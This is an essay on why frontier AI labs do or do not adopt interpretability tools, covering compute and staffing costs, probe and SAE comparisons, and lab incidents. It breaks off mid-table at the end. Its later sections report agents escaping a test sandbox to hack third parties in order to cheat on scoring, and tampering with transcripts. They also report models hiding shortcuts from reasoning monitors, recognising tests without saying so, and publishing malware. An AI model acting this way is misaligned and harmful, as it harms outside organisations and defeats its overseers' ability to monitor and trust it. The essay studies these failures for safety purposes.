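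| | Upper bound | Illustrative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Share used for AI research and development | 100% | 60% |
| Share of that used for safety research | 6% | 6% |
| Share of that used for interpretability | 100% | 20% |
| Interpretability compute per quarter | $594 million | $71 million |

The upper bound is about $2.4 billion a year. It is very loose, since Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on all its cloud compute in 2025. It also applies only to interpretability that Anthropic classes as safety research, and depends on one week in July being typical of the quarter.

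The 20% in the last column is invented, and the 60% may be too high for 2026. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and the company needs chips to serve those customers. If research and development took 40% of the spending, the estimate would fall to about $48 million. Either way, interpretability research would take less than 1% of Anthropic's compute budget.

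Monitoring customers' traffic could easily cost as much. If 40% of spending goes on serving customers, a probe system with 1% overhead costs about $40 million a quarter. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a hypothetical lab disclosure in which safeguard classifiers and all research outside capabilities each get 4% of total compute. Research of both kinds gets 68% in that example, so the research outside capabilities gets about 6% of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's split.

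### The price of a large research project

Gemma Scope, a big interpretability project that Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's small Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind used about 15% as much compute to make it as to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

Fifteen percent sounds like a lot, but Gemma 2 9B is a small model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and Google trained the model on 8 trillion tokens:

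6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

Fifteen percent of that is about 6.5 × 10²² operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, Gemma Scope took about 45,000 chip-hours, which would cost $135,000 at $3 an hour. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that Google DeepMind used slightly under half. With 2 million H100s, Google DeepMind could do that much computation in about a minute and a half.

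Storage may have cost more than computation. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 20 pebibytes costs about $450,000 a month. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the larger Gemma 3 models. At the same price, that would cost $2.2 million a month. A lab can avoid most of this cost by training SAEs on activations as the model produces them, but it then has to rerun the model for each new experiment.

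A lab that only wants to audit its own model also needs far fewer SAEs than Gemma Scope includes. One SAE with about 131,000 features for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers comes to 39 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model has. But if each SAE trains on 8 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as the model did, the full set takes about 0.4% of the model's training compute. Gemma Scope used the rest of its 15% for SAEs with other sizes, settings and positions within each layer, which help outside researchers with many different questions.

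The proportion would be different for a frontier model, but as a rough guide, 0.4% of a $1 billion training cost is $4 million.

An NLA may be cheaper still. If the training cost grows in proportion to computation per token, one successful run to train an NLA for a model that uses 100 times as much computation per token as Gemma-3-27B would cost about $170,000. A team that needed 50 full-size experimental runs to get there would spend $8.5 million, most of it on developing the method. In practice, researchers save a great deal by experimenting on small models first.

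### Does Anthropic lack money?

These amounts are small for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The illustrative $71 million a quarter comes to about 0.2% of that cash over a year.

Computing costs don't explain most of Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, although Rubio-Licht, who reports the figure, largely attributes it to them. Revenue was about $17 billion and compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, so a loss that large requires another $30 billion of expenses. Most of the loss probably comes from an accounting effect similar to the one Mowshowitz uses to explain an earlier loss of about $80 billion. In that case, Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, which forced it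 to revalue notes that were due to turn into shares.

Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of its spending commitments before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. It will need much more revenue to pay for them, and if growth stalls, managers may look for savings in research that has no obvious effect on sales.

Frontier labs also accept compute overhead for safeguards they consider necessary. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7%, and OpenAI accepted about 20% for the monitoring it introduced in August. Neither company would reject a useful audit tool because it cost a few million dollars.

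### Could the chips do something more valuable?

Chips are harder to get than cash. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. 钛媒体 reported that Anthropic's $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term compute commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements. A company that buys compute on those terms probably has little to spare for its researchers.

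The real cost of a research project is therefore the price of the most expensive chips that the lab could give up if it cancelled the project. If short-term compute costs twice as much as long-term compute, Anthropic's most expensive chips cost about 1.5 times its average price, and the real cost of the illustrative $71 million of interpretability compute is $107 million.

A lab might care more about the larger model it could train with those chips. If compute grows fourfold every year, as Josh You estimates for Anthropic's spending, then giving up a fraction x of it sets the lab back by

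t = −ln(1 − x) / ln 4 years

In the illustrative estimate, safety research uses 6% of Anthropic's research compute, and interpretability uses 20% of that, or 1.2% of the total. Doubling interpretability's share would take another 1.2% from everything else and set the lab back about three days. The lab would stay three days behind, but the gap would not grow each year. Doubling all safety research, from 6% to 12%, would set the lab back about 17 days.

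This calculation assumes that progress depends only on compute, so it probably overstates the delay. A delay of seventeen days might worry a company in a close race, but three days is short enough that an ordinary hardware fault during a training run could cause the same delay.

The lab could also take the chips from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers while a regulator limits how much customers lose. Taking chips from capability research, unlike taking them from customers, delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better models. If finishing the capability research would greatly improve the service customers get, they lose less when the chips come only from their share. Otherwise,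 they lose less when some of the chips come from capability research as well.

In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. The 75% and the assumption that more compute produces more safety knowledge are both inputs to the model. The second assumption is doubtful for interpretability. Extra chips help a team with experiments waiting to run, but are of little use if nobody has had time to check the results it already has.

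### The shortage of people

Salaries don't look large compared with the cost of compute. Fifty specialists at $1 million each a year would add $12.5 million a quarter, about a sixth of the illustrative compute estimate. Both numbers are assumptions, but even at three times the cost per person, salaries would still be lower than the compute bill.

Interpretability researchers are also hard to hire. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers in 2025 and offered them enormous pay packages to join Meta's AI lab. Those offers were for AI researchers in general, but they show how hard labs compete for a small group of people. An interpretability researcher who can train and debug large models has skills that every part of a lab wants. High pay can draw specialists from other companies, but training new ones takes years.

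Production work needs an even rarer combination of skills, because connecting a probe to a live service takes an engineer who understands both probes and the lab's own serving software. That engineer could instead be making the serving software more efficient. If Anthropic spends $4 billion a quarter on serving customers, a 1% efficiency gain would save $40 million a quarter, so assigning the engineer to a probe for three months could mean giving up far more than a salary. The S in the adoption inequality can therefore be large even when the payroll is small.

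Anthropic's account of its own workforce gives some support to the idea that people are the main constraint. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The Decoder likewise reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's engineering.

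Both accounts describe the company as a whole, and neither measures how long interpretability projects wait for staff. But the shortage that affects the rest of the company probably affects interpretability too, because someone has to review the code for a probe that goes into a live service and judge the text that an audit produces.

### Whether AI agents can fill the gap

Agents already do much of the routine work in interpretability. In Anthropic's projects, Claude has filtered the transcripts that SAE features flagged during training, and an agent built on Claude has used NLAs to look for a model's hidden motive. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the work across all of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work that Anthropic measured was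 fully autonomous.

Anthropic produced that figure by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. An AI grading AI's contribution could easily be too generous, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The figure doesn't measure how much interpretability work Claude leads.

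AI does most of the reading when Anthropic monitors its own agents. The system that checks finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. At five minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 would take about 208 full-time reviewers, while reviewing 50 takes one person about four hours. This reduction in staff time depends on the ranking, because nobody reviews a serious case that is ranked too low.

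The work that agents can't do limits the overall gain. If agents speed up a share a of a project by a factor of k, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Amdahl's law, originally a formula about computers, also limits how much agents can speed up an audit. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the audit finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only make the audit five times as fast, because people still have to do the remaining 20%. In an interpretability audit, that part includes deciding whether a reading is true and what the lab should do about it.

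Faster development can also use up the time that agents save. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore a rough estimate. If it leads to twice as many models a year, and each model needs two weeks of a specialist's time, a specialist who spent eight weeks a year auditing four models would spend 16 weeks auditing eight.

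If staff are the main constraint, labs should use interpretability more as agents improve, even when chips don't get cheaper. A change at Anthropic fits this prediction. In 2025, researchers ran a special investigation, using hand-tuned steering, to look for hidden test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. By November 2026, a standard pipeline was scoring every transcript in the behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, even though the price of a GPU-hour had risen. Anthropic also had better tools by then, including NLAs, so better agents don't explain the whole change.

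## Whether interpretability adds anything to cheaper methods

Better agents also strengthen the alternatives to interpretability. An agent that can run an NLA on a transcript can also read the transcript, invent new test prompts and search the training data, none of which requires access to activations. An interpretability tool helps a lab only if the tool finds something that these methods miss.

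Suppose there are N harmful cases, the lab's existing monitor catches a share r₀ of them, and the new tool catches a share r₁ of those the monitor missed. The gain in the adoption inequality is then

D₁ − D₀ = N × (1 − r₀) × r₁

How much an interpretability tool adds to an existing method depends on which cases it catches, not just on its accuracy when used alone. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful cases, and a probe tested alone also catches 80. The probe could catch from 0 to 20 of the cases the monitor missed. It would catch 16 of them if the two make unrelated mistakes, and none if they miss the same cases.

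The monitor that sets r₀ is usually one of three black-box methods: prompting a language model to judge the text, testing how a model behaves in invented situations, or chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few readable SAE features is less able to learn accidental patterns in its training data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in an activation.

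The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a public dataset. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions, and made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different tricks, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

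The table shows how well each detector ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

| Detector | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 100% | 99.9% |
| One SAE feature | Much lower | Lower, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly lower than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.1 points below the linear probe | 4 to 5 points below |

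Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The last row suggests one cause. An SAE turns an activation x into an approximation x̂ and leaves an error e = x − x̂. A linear probe's score is therefore

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

A probe that uses only SAE features can't use the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and some of the evidence of harmful intent seems to be there. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible reasons why such probes do worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may also have features for accidental patterns in the data, in which case limiting the probe to a few features wouldn't prevent it from relying on those patterns.

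SAEs did help to clean the data. They revealed that only the harmless training set contained questions, because one of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to treat questions as safe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, could spot such patterns about as well.

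Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes on many other datasets. The SAE probes rarely performed best, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that research, reports no consistent advantage even in difficult conditions. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent. However, Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a separate safety organisation, got a similar result when it used probes to detect deception. They also mention that Anthropic researchers, by contrast, found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting misuse of biology.

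The linear probe that performed best in these comparisons is an interpretability tool. The experiments compared only ways of reading activations, so they don't show whether any of them beats a language model that reads the prompt. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and expected them to be useful for monitoring frontier models with little compute. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini.

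After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

### Choosing problems by measurable use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that their Google DeepMind team had judged its SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The error kept falling, but nobody knew what a lower error would let an SAE do. The team thinks it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start.

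Nanda and colleagues now want each project to have a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested, the proxy task could be to keep a current model from recognising that it is being tested. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something more complicated only when those fail. Even curiosity-driven projects should have a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a task that can confirm what they found.

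Their main example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They say the audit's most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, despite the field's years of work on SAEs. They conclude that SAEs are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it.

Good results on a proxy task can also be misleading. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly admits in its thoughts that it is lying. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

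The team had also lost confidence in its original goal of reverse-engineering a whole network. In the introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Researchers who want a fuller understanding of models have several replies. One, from a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what mechanics or evolution would change, and a rule that research must prove useful within ten years might have excluded both. This is a good argument for funding some open-ended research, and that funding will affect which tools exist in ten years. But the argument gives a lab no reason to put a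 particular tool into production.

Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to comparing interpretability with black-box methods. It argues that interpretability has overhead those methods avoid, yet researchers are still expected to beat them, so work survives by passing this test whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. The comparison is fair for a production decision, though, because the lab has to bear the overhead. The essay's complaint about NLAs is harder to answer. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a particular sentence, and the verbalizer may invent the thought an investigator is trying to detect. An investigator who understood the underlying mechanism could check whether the thought was invented.

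A fuller understanding may also cost less than researchers had assumed. Each layer of a model contains many neurons, small units that each add a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Goodfire now argues that neurons do this less than it seemed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's findings that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and that most neurons had a single identifiable role. If neurons can replace SAE features, a lab can skip training SAEs, which is most of the cost of fitting the tool to each new model. It is still unknown whether the result applies to frontier labs' unpublished designs.

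In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons in open models for safety work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The neurons, which they picked without labelled examples, detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits Google DeepMind's experience that labelled examples are worth collecting when a lab knows what it wants to detect.

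Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning are a better argument for interpretability. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. The usual check is a quiz, but a model can score low either because it has forgotten the answers or because it has only learned to withhold them. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the model's neurons helped to show how. A lab that relied on the quiz might release a model whose dangerous knowledge someone could recover.

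### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

For models that reason in writing, chain-of-thought monitoring is often the strongest black-box alternative to interpretability. If a model writes "I'll edit the test file so the check passes", any competent reader can catch it, and a probe adds almost nothing. The value of interpretability therefore depends on how much important information the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

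Two labs have reported that their newest models leave more out of their written reasoning, or could. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

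The Mythos result weakens an important argument for chain-of-thought monitoring. If a dangerous task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of detecting the attempt. As models get better at solving problems silently, this holds for fewer tasks. However, the result is about what a model can do, and a model that can solve a problem silently does not necessarily hide its plans.

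Google has described how a lab can cause the problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

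The table converts these percentages into counts. It starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that the total rose by the same 26% as the signs of cheating.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would show a 10% fall in cheating while the true number rose by a quarter. A monitor that counted suspicious words would show a far larger fall. If the lab also had a probe that caught half of the unmentioned shortcuts, the probe would add about 6 detections at the start of training and 23 at the end. Its value would nearly quadruple without any improvement in the probe, because the monitor would be missing more of the cheating.

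This cause can be avoided, however. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. The simplest remedy is to leave written reasoning out of the penalty, which is Google's policy and requires no interpretability. The affected run was also small and not part of any production model. The kind of silent problem-solving Anthropic found is harder to prevent if it comes from the same training that makes a model more capable.

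A lab may also fail to notice that its monitoring has become less reliable. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not exist yet.

Interpretability may not fill this gap. When a model stops writing down its reasons, 1 − r₀ rises, but r₁ may be low because probes need labelled examples, and cheating is easiest to label when the model wrote about it. A probe trained on those examples might learn to detect when a model is about to discuss cheating. It would then miss cheating that the model doesn't write about, which is what the lab wanted the probe to catch.

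### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its focus over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what a model is thinking at different levels of detail.

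Lindsey expects that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of a model's thinking happens without words. This makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations. The word "evaluate" implies that the team doesn't yet know how well these methods work as monitors.

Lindsey's second reason is the growing number of investigations into misbehaviour, including real cyberattacks by AI systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find the causes and explain them in public. Those explanations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision. Transcripts contain the action and any justification the model wrote, but that justification may be incomplete or false.

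The third reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A behavioural test can show that training failed to carry over to a particular new situation, but there are far too many situations to test. If researchers could use interpretability to see what a model had learned, they might predict where the training would fail.

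All three reasons concern the need for interpretability, and none depends on it having become cheaper. The first is that existing methods catch less, which lowers D₀. The second is partly that harm has already happened, which raises H. The third is about predicting failures before they happen. We would expect reasons like these if research costs are as small a share of Anthropic's budget as they appear to be. They are weaker evidence about production, because a research team choosing its next projects doesn't have to pay to run a monitor on every conversation. A research team also has an interest in describing its own work as necessary.

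Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, reducing its work on sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than simpler methods in tests. Anthropic's team, by contrast, is responding mainly to the alternatives becoming less effective. Both teams now put more effort into problems in current models and less into complete explanations.

### Where reading activations has won

If labs adopt methods because they have proven useful, they should adopt interpretability first for tasks where it beats a strong black-box method. The table lists the main public comparisons.

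| Task | Black-box competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting known jailbreaks in requests for cyberattacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt | Probe wins, missing 2.4% against 8.7% |
| Detecting cyberattack requests spread over several turns | Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt | Probe loses, missing 26.3% against 13.5% |
| Detecting weapons requests | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange | Roughly equal; the two together do better than either |
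| Naming hidden attributes of a document | The same model reads the document | NLA text wins under almost all ways of asking |
| Finding a planted motive without training data | Agents without activations | NLA wins |
| Finding the motive with the fake documents to search | Text search | NLA adds nothing |
| Detecting reward hacking | Language models read the reasoning | Probe catches some cases they missed |
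| Measuring unspoken test recognition | No known comparison | Unknown |
| Flagging training transcripts with SAE features | No known comparison | Unknown |
| Explaining real incidents | No known comparison | Unknown |

Probes do outperform other methods, but not consistently. Because probes take so little compute to run, a probe only has to perform about as well as a language model, or make different mistakes, to be useful for screening.

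The planted motive is a clearer example of the NLA being useful, because agents without the tool mostly could not find the motive. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the success rate with the NLA at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. Despite this large relative gain, at least 85% of the investigations still failed, so an auditor who got no result from the NLA could not conclude that the model had no hidden motive.

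Detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so is the most important use of interpretability that hasn't been properly compared with text-based methods. Dubach reports that NLAs detected this recognition in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a public coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real traffic. A text-based method might produce the same gap. SWE-bench problems don't look much like ordinary conversations, so another language model could guess from the transcripts which ones a model would recognise as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA measure falls, as it should, when researchers make prompts more realistic, but a good guesser's estimates would probably fall too. A more convincing test would be whether the NLA predicts better than the guesser which transcripts would have gone differently if the model had thought the situation was real.

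Google's decisions fit the usefulness explanation well. Its team reduced SAE research after SAEs performed worse than linear probes, and the company put probes into Gemini after they performed nearly as well as a language model in tests.

Anthropic's use of SAE features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview fits less well. To choose the features, Anthropic needed texts with and without each concept. It could have trained linear probes on the same kind of data, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that they would have been more accurate. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the two methods. It may have had private tests that favoured SAEs, or it may have used SAEs because it had already trained them for other work.

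Evidence that interpretability adds anything to other methods is weakest for the problems Lindsey considers most urgent. Proven usefulness explains its use in screening live traffic better than its use in audits and investigations, where Anthropic seems to have acted on expected usefulness. A lab could gather more evidence by planting different hidden behaviours in several models and giving two groups of agents the same budget to find them, one with only text and the other with activations as well. Real incidents are harder to test because no one planted the cause, so there is no known answer to compare against. The best available check is to trace a finding to something people can confirm without the tool, as Anthropic did with the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching.

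## What incidents changed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to explain real break-ins. The two cases are the best available test of whether a serious failure makes a lab use interpretability. Anthropic's investigators read activations as well as transcripts, while OpenAI's appear to have worked only from text.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment that it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents running on these models got out and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the breach two days later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part.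 They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat on tasks that had no honest solution.

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, but mostly on its own coding agents, not on research tests like this one. OpenAI says in its August 26 technical report that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

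This claim is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating. But OpenAI had already studied this case closely, and a monitor usually does better on a known case than on a new one. If the claim is right, r₀, the share of cases the existing monitor catches, would have been high for this kind of incident, so a probe could have added little.

Better detection might not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They fixed the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7.

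If OpenAI staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. This change may well prevent more harm than a better detector would. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 dangerous runs, but staff stop only half of those, or 45. Perfect detection would raise that to 50, while acting on every alert from the existing monitor would raise it to 90.

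### Did anyone examine the research model?

OpenAI reports reviewing written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for six days. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found that neither OpenAI's report nor METR's contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

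The missing words don't prove that nobody at OpenAI looked. But METR could not run the research model, which caused most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Unless a lab saved the activations at the time, it has to run the model again to get them, so a white-box study of the research model was impossible at that point. OpenAI could presumably still have studied GPT-5.6 Sol.

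Cost was probably not the obstacle. At the price used earlier for NLA text, describing 5,000 tokens from each of 1,300 transcripts would cost about $130,000, while METR used roughly $400,000 of API credits on its text-based investigation. But OpenAI would also have needed an NLA for the model, and the company isn't publicly known to have one.

Henry argues that investigators needed evidence that didn't depend on the agents' account. METR found that agents had tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful tampering. This is a good argument for reading activations while a model runs. It is a much weaker argument for using them in a later investigation, because researchers would have to feed the saved transcript back into the model, and a false transcript would produce activations for events that never happened.

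### OpenAI and Goodfire

During the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to explain the breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic, reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI.

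The price of more than $5 billion would cover over 17 years of Anthropic's interpretability compute at the illustrative $71 million a quarter. OpenAI could read Goodfire's papers for free, so it must have wanted something else, most likely the people and the software they had built. This fits the earlier evidence that skilled staff are scarcer than chips, although a buyer would also have got Goodfire's other business, including tools for biology and robotics.

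The breaches were not the only reason for interest in Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire who argues that neural networks are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Others are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's long essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models at under 0.01%. Someone who found Cammarata persuasive might have wanted to buy Goodfire even without the incidents.

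On November 16, OpenAI announced a smaller deal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as organisations whose staff will work inside the company.

| Term | What OpenAI and Goodfire agreed |
|---|---|
| Scope | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment |
| Main audience | OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer |
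| Access | Internal resources that the work requires, which can include model checkpoints, training data, source code and talks with staff |
| Publication | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |
| Length | Apparently not public |

Apollo's terms are more detailed. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

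Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

This seems a fair criticism of Goodfire's independence, but it also suggests that OpenAI is adopting interpretability. An outside evaluator who reads activations is checking the lab, whereas a contractor who reads them to debug a training run is doing the lab's own work. If Goodfire's readings lead OpenAI to repair a training task or stop a run, interpretability will have become part of how OpenAI makes its models. For now the agreement is a pilot, and OpenAI has not promised to act on any particular result.

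### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been working on security exercises built by an outside company, which had left internet access open by mistake. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

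A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI counted 19 attempts to hack third parties. AISI's researchers were unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

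In the most serious of Anthropic's own cases, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have relied on the model's statements alone.

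### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, an NLA and the template lens (T-lens), to check whether Mythos 5's internal state matched what it wrote. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a given word in a large collection of text. If an activation strongly resembles the average for "perhaps", for example, the model may be representing doubt even if it writes something more confident.

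The table sets their results beside the experiments that used only text.

| Method | Access needed | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
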